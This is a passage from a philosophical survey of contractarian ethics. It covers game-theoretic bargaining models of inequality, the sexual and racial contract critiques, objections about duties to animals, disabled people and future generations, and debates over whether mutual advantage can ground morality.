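From the fifth round on, Adam demands 6 and Eve demands 4. He has not threatened her and has nothing against her group. He gets the larger share because holding out would have hurt her more than him. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor 2016) finds that academics with less to lose if a joint project fails can gain an advantage over their partners in a similar way.

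People can also benefit from the fallbacks of others in their group. In one of LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations, members of two groups met at random for 100 rounds and then each kept a single partner. A few powerful members of one group had a fallback of 4.5, and everyone else had none. By the end, 90 per cent of the powerful members were demanding the larger share. So were 31 per cent of the others in their group, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful, because the other group had learned to demand less from dealing with the powerful members. This might help explain why women who earn as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework, though older norms about gender could explain it too.

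Such advantages can grow. In one of O'Connor's models, a group that gets better terms now has a better fallback in later bargaining, and one group always ends up permanently ahead.

### The sexual contract and the racial contract

In these simulations, even the disadvantaged gain something from each exchange, and nobody forces them to take part. The political theorist Carole Pateman and the philosopher Charles Mills argue that actual social contracts have been worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pateman argues in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that men have implicitly agreed among themselves to uphold their power over women. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills argues that white people have made an actual agreement, sometimes explicitly, to enforce white supremacy. The parties to this contract value their own group's lives more highly, keep political power from everyone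 else and think of themselves as intellectually superior. Pateman and Mills describe these contracts to explain and condemn oppression.

O'Connor points out that the models do not capture the history behind Mills's contract, which white people made with each other and whose results they imposed on others by conquest, enslavement and killing. But the models do suggest how inequality could outlast the violence that created it. When O'Connor had some people in the models begin by expecting the majority to get more, the majority's advantage increased, even though everyone afterwards did what worked best for them.

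Contractarians can reply that the sexual and racial contracts were irrational, since women and non-white people have as much to contribute to cooperation as anyone else. This is a good argument against refusing to deal with them but a poor one against exploiting them. In the simulated class system, a dark player gets 70 from a light partner and only 50 from another dark one, so it would get 20 less each time it treated a light partner as an equal.

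Pateman thinks contract theory by its nature permits domination. Mills thinks philosophers can rescue the theory by starting from existing injustice and asking how people should end it. But his version assumes that people are moral equals, which makes it contractualist. It would not persuade someone who asks only what they stand to gain.

### By what standard one stable arrangement is better

A custom of splitting a good 70–30 and a custom of splitting it 50–50 can both be stable. Both are Pareto-optimal and produce the same total, so someone who prefers the equal split needs a further standard.

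Gauthier can condemn much of the history that Pateman and Mills describe, because his proviso excludes gains from coercion. He also argued in 1984 that sociability becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to accept practices that would otherwise be against their interests. By this standard, a marriage is exploitative if the wife carries burdens that she would reject if she did not love her husband. But a light player feels no affection for dark players and still does better to accept 30 than to refuse. Nobody coerced the light players either, so a custom that arose by chance passes both tests. O'Connor raises a similar difficulty for Robert Nozick's view that a distribution is just if it came about through just steps.

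Gauthier's bargaining rule gives him a reason to prefer equal shares here. The players have the same fallback and could each claim up to 100, so under the unequal custom the light players concede 70 per cent and the dark players 30 per cent, although with equal shares nobody would concede more than half. This is the clearest answer that any of the three offers, but it depends on Gauthier's disputed claim that rational people would measure concessions in this way. It also does not help those with a worse fallback, since the rule too would give Adam 70 dollars when he has the outside job.

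Binmore treats reform as a move from the present social contract, his disagreement point, to a better equilibrium. This works well when the present contract is wasteful. But if it already divides a cake of 100 into 70 for dark players and 30 for light players, any gain for light players would be a loss for dark players, who would have no reason to agree. Even if the cake grew to 120, his egalitarian rule with equal social indices would add 10 to each side, giving 80 and 40 and leaving the gap unchanged.

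Binmore could answer that customs gradually come to reflect bargaining power, which is equal in this case. LaCroix and O'Connor cite a related proof by Peyton Young that, when two populations bargain, the most durable custom in the very long run is the one Nash's rule selects. But if one group has a better fallback, the most durable custom favours that group. Judging customs by how long they would last therefore brings back the threat advantage that Rawls objected to. Binmore would probably not object, since he claims no moral authority for his own hopes.

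Skyrms says in his 2007 lecture that existing social contracts are "not altogether admirable" and that people can try to change them. His models can identify a custom that wastes what people could have shared, which everyone has reason to regret. But the models give no grounds for preferring a 50–50 split to a 70–30 split, so although Skyrms can consistently admire some contracts more than others, his standard for doing so has to come from elsewhere.

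An obvious standard is that nobody should get less because of a meaningless marker. One way to apply it is to ask whether people would accept the custom if they did not know which colour they would be. But as with Skyrms's split of 99 to 1, they would not object if they cared only about their average share. In any case, the dark players do know their colour, and they have no self-interested reason to set that knowledge aside.

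Dark players would have a reason to change if enough light players refused to give way. A dark player who demands 70 gets nothing from a light player who demands 50, so once more than two light players in seven demand 50, dark players do better to demand 50 too. Until then, a light player who refuses loses 30 at every meeting with a dark player, so no light player gains by refusing alone. This is why O'Connor expects moral education and anti-bias training to achieve little by themselves, and puts more hope in protest, redistribution and places where disadvantaged people can organize. If the light players did organize, they would win equal shares by making disagreement worse for the dark players, which is itself a use of threat advantage.

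## Those who have nothing to offer or to threaten

The light players in the simulated class system got poor terms, but a dark player still lost something whenever one of them refused to deal. Some beings have no such leverage, because nobody would be worse off without their cooperation. Critics of contractarianism argue from their case roughly as follows:

1. People have moral duties only to those with whom they can cooperate to mutual advantage.
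2. Some beings can neither benefit other people nor harm them.
3. So nobody has any duties to these beings.
4. But people do have duties to them, including at least a duty not to torture them.

The first two steps entail the third, which contradicts the fourth. Since the second step is hard to deny, critics conclude that the first is false. The objection hardly affects Skyrms, because he mainly explains how norms arise.

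### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that its members could never resist or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain how people dealt with them, and that they could have no rights or property.

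Hume's creatures may have plenty to offer, such as their labour, but they cannot withhold it, so people can take it without bargaining. The same reasoning would apply to humans if they ever had to deal with far stronger beings.

Hume wrote that European settlers in the Americas had been tempted to imagine that they stood in this relation to the native peoples, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, observes that Hume says no more than this, so it is hard to know how he would have shown that the settlers were unjust as well as inhumane. He might have said that they were wrong about the facts, because the native peoples could and did resist, but then the injustice would depend on how well the victims could fight back.

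### Who falls outside the agreement

A person can contribute something and still fall outside a mutually advantageous agreement. Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that inclusion depends on whether people add more than they take out. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of food and share them equally. If an eleventh person joins and adds 12 units, each share rises from 10 to about 10.2. If she adds only 4, each share falls to about 9.5, and the original ten would do better without her.

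Temporary dependence is not a serious problem for contractarians, because sleepers wake up, most sick people recover and most children grow up to contribute. Van Schoelandt (2022) notes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep. The hard cases are animals, people who are not yet born, and people whose severe disabilities will always prevent them from contributing as much as they need.

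Gauthier acknowledged in 1986 that his theory does not support all the "plain duties" of conventional morality. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The philosopher Peter Vallentyne calls this Gauthier's "hard line" and says it also excludes children and future generations. Gauthier, however, tried to include future generations with an argument about how generations overlap.

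### Big and Little

One thought experiment shows that some people would have little protection even if they could contribute. Two men, Big and Little, can each give himself one happy day or give the other two. These choices produce the payoffs of Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each man gets 2 if both help and 1 if neither does. If they could read each other's dispositions, Gauthier would expect them to cooperate.

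But Big can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he has no reason to make an agreement with Little, because an agreement would give him only two.

Little's protection shrinks as his contribution does. While he can give Big two happy days, he is safe as long as burning him would bring Big less than two. If he can give only 1.1 days, Big will burn him for 1.2. If he can give nothing, Big will burn him for anything more than the one day Big could make for himself. Even when burning him would bring less than that, Little is safe only because Big has something better to do, and Big doesn't take Little's suffering into account. Farm animals are in a similar position, since people get more from eating them than they could offer in exchange for their lives.

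Gauthier's proviso forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's, so Big would violate it by burning Little. But Gauthier's reason for accepting the proviso is that people need it to reach stable agreements, and Big doesn't want an agreement with Little. Other people might refuse to deal with Big afterwards, but if they are purely self-interested, they will refuse only if they fear for themselves, and those who are worth more to Big alive don't have much reason to fear him. Big would certainly reject the burning if he did not know which of the two men he was going to be, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are.

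### Insurance and trust

The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that a contractarian agreement would include far more disabled people than critics suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that everyone gains when one more person can contribute. Many disabled people already contribute, and many others could if society provided rehabilitation or adapted its buildings and jobs. For those who could not contribute, Becker proposes social insurance that guarantees a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it.

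The argument for rehabilitation works only if the benefit to everyone else exceeds the cost. If a ramp would allow someone to do work worth 80,000 dollars to other people, those people have a self-interested reason to build it if it costs 50,000 dollars, but not if it costs 100,000. Eriksson therefore concludes that the case for adapting society has to be made separately for each kind of disability, and will sometimes fail.

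Insurance has a different limit. Suppose that 1,000 healthy people each have a 1 per cent chance of needing care that costs 100,000 dollars. They can expect ten cases, so each pays a premium of 1,000 dollars. If the scheme also covers ten people who have needed such care since birth and cannot pay, the premium doubles to 2,000 dollars. The healthy would gain nothing by paying the extra 1,000 dollars, because they know that they were not born needing this care. They might agree to pay it if they did not know their own condition, but the scheme would then be contractualist.

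Becker could perhaps extend the scheme by appealing to prospective parents, who do not know whether their child will be born disabled and may want insurance against it. This would cover many people disabled from birth, but only because their parents cared about them, and Gauthier leaves such affections out of the bargain. Without this extension, Becker's argument covers people who can contribute more than their support costs, and those who become disabled after joining the scheme. It does not cover animals or future people.

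Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, also writing in 2005, suggest that even very dependent people contribute something that others overlook. Agreements are easier to enforce when people trust each other. Someone who relies on carers can choose to set aside fears of neglect and trust those carers, which helps create a climate of trust that benefits everybody.

Eriksson doubts that this benefit would usually exceed the cost of care, since people can be trusting without being disabled. Disabled people also differ in temperament, and some are not trusting at all. Eriksson objects similarly to the idea that dependent people repay their carers with love. Someone whose survival depended on making a carer feel loved would put it at risk by complaining of abuse. The argument from trust covers people who understand their dependence and respond with trust that others value enough to care for them. It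 leaves out people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, who are the hardest case for contractarians.

### Protection through someone who cares

Someone who cannot bargain may have a friend who can bargain for them. The philosopher Andrew Cohen argues in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (2008) that contractors can accept norms that give some animals moral standing in this way. In his example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing. If she agrees and then harms Rosko, she breaks a duty to the dog as well as one to Bob.

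This improves on treating Rosko as Bob's property, because the agreement gives Jane a duty to the dog himself. But the duty exists only because Bob wanted it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that such standing depends on whom the contractors happen to care about. They may choose to protect only certain animals, and only when this doesn't conflict with their other interests. A stray dog has no one like Bob to seek an agreement on its behalf. Eriksson makes the same point about disabled people whose parents loved them but have died.

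The arrangement also puts those who care at a disadvantage. If Jane knows how much Bob loves Rosko, she can demand better terms for herself in return for leaving the dog alone. Susan Dimock feared this exploitation when she defended leaving affection out of the bargain.

Cohen's argument can cover any being that a contractor cares about enough to bargain for, including animals, severely disabled people and the contractor's future grandchildren. It helps explain why many societies protect dogs much better than pigs. But it gives people no reason to treat pigs better if nobody with bargaining power cares what happens to them.

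### A practice of aid that includes those who cannot repay

Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who works with game theory, tries to protect dependent people without relying on anyone's affection. In his book *Strategic Justice*, he describes a repeated game in which people meet in pairs. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to share with a recipient. An active recipient can destroy the good if the offer seems too small, but an inactive one can only take what the provider gives. People move between these roles, as they do when they fall ill and recover.

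Self-interested providers would be tempted to give inactive recipients nothing. Vanderschraaf's solution is a rule that makes each person's treatment depend on their past conduct:

- Everyone starts out innocent, and becomes guilty by offering an innocent person less than half.
- Providers offer half to innocent recipients and nothing to guilty ones.
- Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and destroy the good if the provider is guilty, however generous the offer.

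Under this rule, a provider who gives nothing to an inactive person today will get nothing when she is a recipient, and active recipients will destroy whatever she produces. People who can never provide can never become guilty, so they always receive half.

Eriksson reports that the rule can benefit someone even if everyone she meets while providing is inactive, as long as she herself is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time. One can get this figure by supposing that half of the good is worth about 71 per cent as much to her as the whole, because she meets her most urgent needs first. By sharing, she then loses 0.29 of the whole's value each time she provides and gains 0.71 each time she is inactive. If she is always in one of these two roles, she breaks even when she is inactive 29 per cent of the time.

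This is a good argument for helping people who are sometimes dependent. But Eriksson points out that contributors would do better still under a rule that excluded people who could never provide. When a provider met such a person, she would keep a good worth 1 to her instead of a share worth 0.71, and she would lose nothing later, because that person will never have anything to share. If nobody could tell permanent dependence from temporary dependence, contributors might have to help everyone or no one, but Eriksson says that in practice it is usually easy to tell.

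The punishments in Vanderschraaf's model can enforce either rule, which is an instance of the folk theorem. They give each person a reason to follow whichever rule the others enforce, but give contributors no reason to prefer the more generous one. The model therefore covers people who are sometimes dependent, and shows that a stable practice can also cover those who are permanently dependent. The model does not limit the inactive role to humans, so a society could include animals on the same terms or leave them out.

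Van Schoelandt accepts that theories of mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection for the vulnerable, but replies that this is too much to demand of a conception of justice. The reply would be fair if the critic wanted a theory to keep Little safe, but the critic wants to be able to say that Big *wrongs* Little by burning him. A contractarian who takes duties from the established rule cannot say this if the rule excludes Little.

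Sugden explains how the more generous rule might arise without being in the contributors' interest. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities would take up a collection for a colleague who was sick or injured. No self-interested worker would have made such an arrangement with someone who could never contribute. But once the arrangement existed, people could easily extend the rule that excused the sick from paying to anyone unable to pay. They might also have thought it inhumane to turn away someone who, through no fault of their own, could not pay. This account is plausible, but it relies on habit and compassion to explain aid to those who can never contribute, which mutual advantage cannot explain.

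### People not yet born

People alive today can harm later generations, who cannot do anything to them in return. Gauthier answered that generations overlap. Each person cooperates with people who are older and younger, and the younger ones must in turn offer acceptable terms to those who come after them. For example, a daughter may refuse to look after her father in old age if he has spent the money she will need to secure her own care. People might therefore have a self-interested reason to save for descendants they will never meet.

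Joseph Heath turned this idea into a repeated game in 1997. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, uses a simpler version to show where it fails. Four people are alive in each twenty-year period, and in every period the oldest dies and a new person is born. They farm a field together, and each cooperator gets a payoff of twice the number of cooperators. Anyone who defects gets 3 more than that, and if nobody cooperates, they all get 3.

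The oldest person always defects, since nobody can punish them later. The others cooperate because a defection would end cooperation for the rest of their lives. Each person gets 6 in every period until their last, when they get 9, for a lifetime total of 27.

Now suppose the people in the first period can use a fertilizer that increases their harvest but ruins the soil from the fifth period onwards. People in the fourth period would then have no future cooperation to lose, so they would all defect. People in the third period would foresee this and defect too, and by the same reasoning so would people in the second and first periods. Heath concludes that people in the first period have good reason not to use the fertilizer.

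But if the soil recovers in the sixth period, cooperation can survive. The table shows what each person gets, from the oldest to the youngest.

| Period | Without fertilizer | With fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 12, 9, 9, 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |
| 4 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 4, 4 |
| 5 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 |

In the fourth period, the two youngest people still cooperate because they will live to see the soil recover. Everyone alive in the first period gains from the fertilizer. The next three people to be born get 22 over their lifetimes instead of 27, and the one after them gets 24. They cannot deter the use of the fertilizer, because they would only lose more by refusing to cooperate.

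Arrhenius adds that the damage can be permanent, provided that it leaves later people slightly better off cooperating than not. Overlap between generations therefore protects future people from damage that would make cooperation pointless, but not from being left with almost nothing. *A Contract on Future Generations?* argues that the problem is harder than a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that it affects contractualists such as Rawls as well as Gauthier. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma gain if both cooperate, but the first generation to save for its successors loses by doing so, because they can never compensate it.

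### Accepting the exclusion or limiting the theory

A contractarian can accept that nobody owes anything to those who have nothing to offer or to threaten. Gauthier advised "trusting theory rather than intuition", and asked what weight a reader's moral intuitions could have if morality belongs to the theory of rational choice. This fits his view that traditional morality may have no single rationale. He can also say that people who care about Little are free to protect him.

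The argument removes any duty to refrain from torturing the excluded, as well as any duty to aid them. Losing only the duty to aid would be easier to accept, since many people disagree about how much the healthy owe to those who cannot work. But the belief that Big does something wrong is surely more secure than any theory of rational bargaining. Gauthier could keep his theory as an account of when cooperation is rational, but he would then have to give up the claim that it is a theory of morality.

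The alternative, which Hume held, is that mutual advantage is the basis of justice, while other duties have a different source. Sugden argues that Hume did not regard duties of humanity as weaker than duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children comes from natural affection, and Hume thought that a rich man had a moral obligation to share with people in need. In Hume's Britain, the law also required parishes to support the destitute. For Hume, duties of humanity and duties of justice differ in the feelings that produce them, and Sugden sees no need for a further distinction.

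Vanderschraaf asks for more, because he thinks most people believe that justice itself protects the vulnerable. Hume's example suggests why this might matter. His creatures could expect gentle treatment but could not own anything, and a disabled person treated kindly on those terms has no right to object if the kindness stops. A law could create such a right, as the poor laws did for the destitute, but humanity, rather than justice, would have to justify it.

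Scanlon can limit his theory in this way, since his contractualism covers only what people owe to each other. He can say that the reason not to torture a deer for fun comes from another part of morality. This does little harm to his theory, because he never tried to derive all moral reasons from agreement or self-interest.

A duty to spare Little that does not depend on a bargain would be a serious problem for Gauthier, because he set out to give every rational person a reason to be moral, whatever they cared about. If the duty comes from sympathy, as Hume would say, it gives no reason to Big, who has no sympathy. If it comes from a moral truth that applies to Big regardless of his feelings, then Gauthier has accepted the kind of reason he hoped to do without. That truth would presumably also forbid Big to burn people who were useful to him, so he would have a reason to spare them that did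 not depend on any bargain.

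## Whether a stable and advantageous arrangement amounts to morality

If Big ought to spare Little even though no bargain protects Little, morality includes something besides mutually advantageous arrangements. Someone who denies that morality includes anything more could be making a claim about what moral words refer to, proposing a replacement for ordinary morality, or arguing that morality could not be anything else.

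### Three forms of the claim

People who talked about water were talking about H₂O long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Hogan (2016), in *Grounding Deliberative Contractualism*, uses this example to explain that philosophers want a foundation for morality to account for what makes the moral facts what they are. In the same way, "unfair" might refer to breaches of a stable and mutually advantageous arrangement, even if nobody who uses the word thinks of it that way. But then most of what people call unfair would have to be such a breach, just as most of what they called water turned out to be H₂O.

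An example of Binmore's makes it doubtful that a stable and advantageous arrangement amounts to morality. When a dish runs short at a polite dinner party, the guests divide it without discussion, and all of them would say that each person should take a fair share. How much they take depends partly on their social rank. In the eighteenth century, a poor relation who was only tolerated at the table had to take very little. If "fair" means whatever custom dictates, the small portion was fair and a guest who thought it customary but unfair was mistaken, yet many people today would agree with that guest.

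The proposal to replace ordinary morality avoids this difficulty. Its defenders can admit that moral words don't refer to mutually advantageous arrangements, and suggest that people keep the parts of morality that mutual advantage supports and drop the rest. They expect to lose some familiar duties, so a duty they cannot explain does not refute them. But they have to show that what remains is worth having and that people have reason to give up the rest.

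The claim that morality can only be mutual advantage usually rests on rejecting the alternatives, such as divine commands or moral truths independent of human life. But if the alternatives fail, there may be no such thing as morality. Because nobody has ever had magical powers, we conclude that there are no witches, not that witches are really women who know about herbs. Someone who has ruled out every other account of morality still has to show that mutual advantage resembles morality closely enough to be called morality.

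Gauthier's 1986 book is best read as a proposal to replace traditional morality. He suspects that traditional morality is a jumble of views, and he trusts his theory over moral intuitions when they conflict, which would be strange if he were reporting what people already mean by morality. Binmore claims that morality can be nothing other than a stable and advantageous arrangement, and he writes that conventional ideas of moral responsibility are "built on foundations of sand". Skyrms makes none of these claims, since explaining where the concept of justice came from does not settle what justice is.

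### Whose loss makes an act wrong

Suppose a man who cares only about himself finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. Assume the homeless man has enough to offer others that the agreement includes him. What did the attacker do wrong, on Gauthier's theory?

The homeless man would never have accepted terms that let people beat him. The attacker gains from living under the terms that people would accept, and others will exclude him if they can tell that he is disposed to break those terms, so he loses more than he gains by having this disposition. The victim's pain matters only because it explains what he would have bargained for, and the attacker's mistake is ultimately that he has managed his own affairs badly.

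The American philosopher Jean Hampton described a failing of this kind. In *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, a review of her collected essays, Matravers recounts her example of someone who has to lecture early the next morning but drinks another glass of wine at dinner. Hampton thought that such a person is defiant rather than weak, because he acts as if, just this once, the wine will have no effect. If moral rules bind people only because the rules serve their interests, then wrongdoing is the same sort of defiance, and the attacker has made the same kind of mistake as the lecturer.

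According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Southwood argues in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010) that contractarianism gives wrongdoers no reason to feel guilt or remorse. At most, it gives them reason to be angry with themselves for acting irrationally. A lecturer who drinks too much wine may be annoyed with himself the next morning, but an attacker owes an apology to the man he beat. Other people also blame and punish the attacker, which they would not do if he had merely been imprudent.

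On this view, it also does not matter whether the other party can feel anything. A company feels nothing but may be well worth cooperating with. Beating a man would therefore be wrong for the same kind of reason as failing to deliver gravel to a company, although bargainers would presumably agree on a heavier penalty for the beating.

One reply the Stanford Encyclopedia offers on Gauthier's behalf is that his theory does take other people's concerns into account, through the Lockean proviso and the bargain that settles the rules. This is true of what the rules require. A contractarian can add that people who follow a rule needn't think about why it is worth having. A doctor may have chosen medicine for the salary and still set a broken arm because the patient is in pain. But if the doctor asked why the patient's pain should matter to her, a contractarian could only answer that she does better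 overall by treating it as if it mattered.

The other reply is that Kant's theory is open to the same objection, because it also appeals to the agent's own rationality. The parallel is weak, because for a Kantian being rational includes respecting other people. The attacker therefore fails to respect the man in the alley, whereas for a contractarian he only fails to look after his own interests.

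The encyclopedia also reports an objection by the philosopher Anita Superson, who distinguishes several kinds of moral sceptic. One asks why she should be moral, and another thinks it is enough to do the right thing, whatever her motive. Superson argues that Gauthier answers only the first. He can give the attacker a reason to walk past the homeless man, but not a reason to do so for the man's sake.

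Gauthier's difficulty comes partly from the person he is trying to convince. An appeal to sympathy would return the focus to the victim, but it would give the attacker no more reason to stop than it gives Big. Gauthier wants to give even this man a reason, and he can base it only on what the man already wants. Because the man is self-centred, that reason is bound to sound self-centred too.

### Learning to care about fellow cooperators

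Hampton also objected to the assumption that people value dealing with each other only for what they get out of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thought such people would probably fail to keep their agreements, because they could not make themselves moral without some natural inclination to be so. She argues similarly in her work on Hobbes. If greed and fear cause the war of all against all, people will still be greedy and afraid after they make a contract. If they fight because they reason like players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they will keep reasoning that way.

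Gauthier replies in the last chapter of *Morals by Agreement* by describing what he calls the liberal individual, someone whose character has developed through living on fair terms with others. He thinks such people come to value cooperation for itself and to care about those they cooperate with, especially when they do things together that nobody could do alone. For example, a violinist might join an orchestra only because she can't play a symphony by herself, but after a few years enjoy making music with the others and worry about the cellist's injured hand.

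Gauthier can leave affection out of the bargain and still welcome it afterwards because he first requires cooperation to benefit people who feel nothing for each other. If it does, they can safely become attached, since nobody is using their affection to get them to accept bad terms.

This is a plausible picture of how many people behave. To cooperate fairly, they have to keep track of what others want, and they may soon find it easier to care about this than to keep working out how it affects their own returns. Ordinary moral life also involves far more reputation and returned favours than philosophers' examples about rescuing strangers suggest. People can even feel warmly towards a partner whose aims they don't share, because neither cheated when they could have.

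But the reply depends on human psychology, and some people never develop these feelings. The attacker may be one of them, and he is the person Gauthier set out to convince. The feelings also extend mainly to fellow cooperators, and they don't explain why it is wrong to hurt someone. The violinist now thinks that the cellist's pain matters in itself. If she is right, it already mattered before they met, so their cooperation didn't make it matter. If it matters only because she has come to care, then a stranger who breaks the cellist's hand makes no mistake by ignoring the pain.

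### Why a norm lasts and why anyone should follow it

Binmore and Skyrms face a different problem, the gap between explaining a norm and justifying it. A dark player in the simulated class system who wonders whether he should take the larger share can learn from the model that doing so benefits him, but not whether it is right. Similarly, we might explain duelling by pointing out that men who refused lost their standing, without thinking that an insulted man ought to fight.

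Binmore holds that morality has no authority beyond a stable and advantageous arrangement. He draws on the Australian philosopher John Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no objective values, and credits him with the lesson that nobody will understand how morality works without anthropology and game theory. He dismisses as wishful thinking Rawls's claim that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions. He also rejects moral absolutes, because a different evolutionary history would have given humans a different way of choosing among equilibria. If our foraging ancestors had had leaders to settle their disputes, we might feel about obedience as we now feel about fairness, and Binmore would have no basis for saying that we were wrong.

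He nevertheless thinks people should use fairness. He calls it "a tool supplied by Nature", which people can use to improve their lives, as they would repair a house with whatever was in the toolbox. To those who find this dispiriting, he replies that the truth doesn't depend on whether we like it. He is sorry that the theory of relativity probably means humans will never reach the stars, but he doesn't see this as a reason to go back to Newton. He also compares giving up moral absolutes to losing one's religion. Believers often expect life to fall apart without God, he says, but those who lose their faith find that it goes on much as before, and they are no less kind than churchgoers.

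The comparison with losing belief in God is only partly reassuring. Most people who stop believing in God still believe that cruelty is wrong, so we can't learn from their experience what would happen if they gave up that belief too. Calling fairness a tool also leaves open what to use it for. The guests at the dinner party all want to avoid a quarrel, and fairness serves that purpose well. But the poor relation also wants more to eat. On Binmore's account, custom will in the long run give him only what his bargaining power would, so he has good reason to look for some means other than fairness to get more.

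Jan Narveson tries to justify morality, not just explain it. In *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), he defends a contract based on self-interest as the only rational basis for morals. Moral rules apply to everyone, so he looks for reasons that everyone has, and he finds them in people's interests. Religion and ideals can't supply such reasons because people disagree about them, and someone who doesn't share a moral intuition has no reason to defer to those who do. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Narveson says people are motivated to accept morality first because they are "vulnerable to the depredations of others", and second because they can all benefit from cooperation.

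According to the encyclopedia, a contract motivated mainly by fear of other people leads to a libertarian state that does little more than protect people from each other, while one motivated mainly by the gains from cooperation can support a government that does more for its citizens. So people who agree that self-interest is the only basis for morality may still disagree about what morality requires.

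Narveson's argument is a good reply to anyone who offers only an intuition. But it assumes that people have reason to do only what serves their existing interests, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that moral rules must be acceptable to everyone, but a powerful group pursuing its own interests needs only the agreement of those who could cause it trouble.

Hampton (1992), in *Rational Choice and the Law*, finds hidden moral assumptions in a similar project by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who had written that justification is "a matter of rationality alone". Coleman wanted laws to serve each person's interests, capture all available gains and divide them as rational bargainers would. Hampton argues that Coleman's defences of particular legal practices succeed only because they also rely on ideas of human equality and worth. His requirement that the state justify itself to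 every individual under its authority may rely on such an idea.

Hampton raises another doubt about imagined agreements. Suppose a flood destroys a half-built house, and the contract between the builder and the client doesn't mention floods. A court might ask what they would have agreed if they had been fully rational and had thought of it. Critics say the court is just choosing the most efficient outcome, in which case the imagined agreement adds nothing. If it chooses any other outcome, it is unclear why the real builder and client should accept it. Coleman answers that rational parties would have agreed in advance to let courts impose efficient terms. But they would presumably do so only because they already thought efficient terms were best. Hampton sees the same problem in political theory, where the principles that lead people to agree seem to provide all the justification.

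### Realist and Kantian answers

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or has agreed to. For a realist, the homeless man's pain is itself a reason for the attacker not to beat him, even though the attacker doesn't care about it. Hogan's example of a realist explanation is that torturing someone for fun is wrong because people have dignity and value. Realism fits the way people feel about guilt and blame, and it protects those who have nothing to offer. A realist can value mutually advantageous arrangements for the good they do and still call some of them unjust.

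Mackie thought that such truths would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to know them. A realist can answer that contractarians rely on something similar. Someone who doesn't care at all about the agony he will suffer next year still seems to have a reason to prevent it. Contractarians who agree have accepted a reason that doesn't depend on what he cares about now, so they can't dismiss the homeless man's pain merely because the attacker doesn't care about it. They could deny that there is any reason to prevent one's own future agony if one doesn't care about it now, but this is hard to believe.

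Kantians look for the authority of morality in the relations between rational people. Matravers explains that Hampton took from Hobbes the idea that people may legitimately look after themselves, and from Kant the idea that every person has intrinsic worth. On her view, a relationship is just if it divides benefits and burdens in a way that respects each person's worth. A wrongdoer treats his victim as if the victim were worth less than he really is, and punishment is a way of rejecting that treatment. This explains why the attacker has wronged the homeless man and not just failed himself. But Hampton still had to explain where this worth comes from, and Matravers doubts that she managed to combine it with a Hobbesian outlook, which excludes it.

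Southwood also offers a theory of his own. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, he uses the word "contractualism" for both Hobbesian and Kantian theories, and he requires a theory both to describe morality accurately and to explain it. He thinks that the Hobbesian kind fails the first test and Scanlon's kind the second. Scanlon says that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Southwood objects that people can reasonably reject a principle that allows cruelty only if cruelty is already wrong, so their reasonable rejection can't explain why it is wrong.

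Southwood proposes that morality is the code people would agree to live by if they deliberated perfectly. They would be sincere, share what they knew, listen to each other, try to persuade and examine their own commitments. He argues that people who deliberate together are already accountable to each other, and that this gives them moral reasons. The homeless man would then have standing to demand that the attacker leave him alone.

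The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two doubts about Southwood's theory. People may care more about being a parent or a professional than about being good deliberators, and so have stronger reasons of other kinds. People who deliberate well also often disagree, so there may be no single code they would all accept. Hogan adds that the theory is circular in the same way as Scanlon's, because Southwood's idea of good deliberation already includes moral ideas.

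If Hogan is right, Southwood's theory and Gauthier's have opposite faults. Southwood arrives at a reason that concerns the victim, but only by assuming that people owe each other something. Gauthier's explanation is more ambitious because he assumes nothing moral at the start, but he ends up with a reason that concerns the attacker, so what he explains is less like morality.

### How much of ordinary morality fits

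Mutual advantage accounts for some parts of ordinary morality much better than others.

| Part of ordinary morality | What mutual advantage supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping promises** | Promises that make people worth trusting | Promises that one can safely break in secret |
| **Returning favours** | Favours between people who will meet again | Gratitude to someone who can never help again |
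| **Fair division** | Equal shares for people in equal positions | Larger shares for those in greater need |
| **Freedom to pursue one's own projects** | Limits on how much others can demand | Very little |
| **Impartial concern** | Concern for people worth cooperating with | Concern for everyone else |
| **Rights against the powerful** | Protection for those who can resist or refuse to cooperate | Protection for those who can't |
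| **Duties without return** | Aid that insurance or someone's affection would provide | Aid to those whom neither covers |

The first three rows fit well, despite some gaps. Gauthier would deny the gap for promises, since he argues that it is rational to keep even a promise one could safely break. His argument depends on his disputed claim that it is rational to act on a useful disposition.

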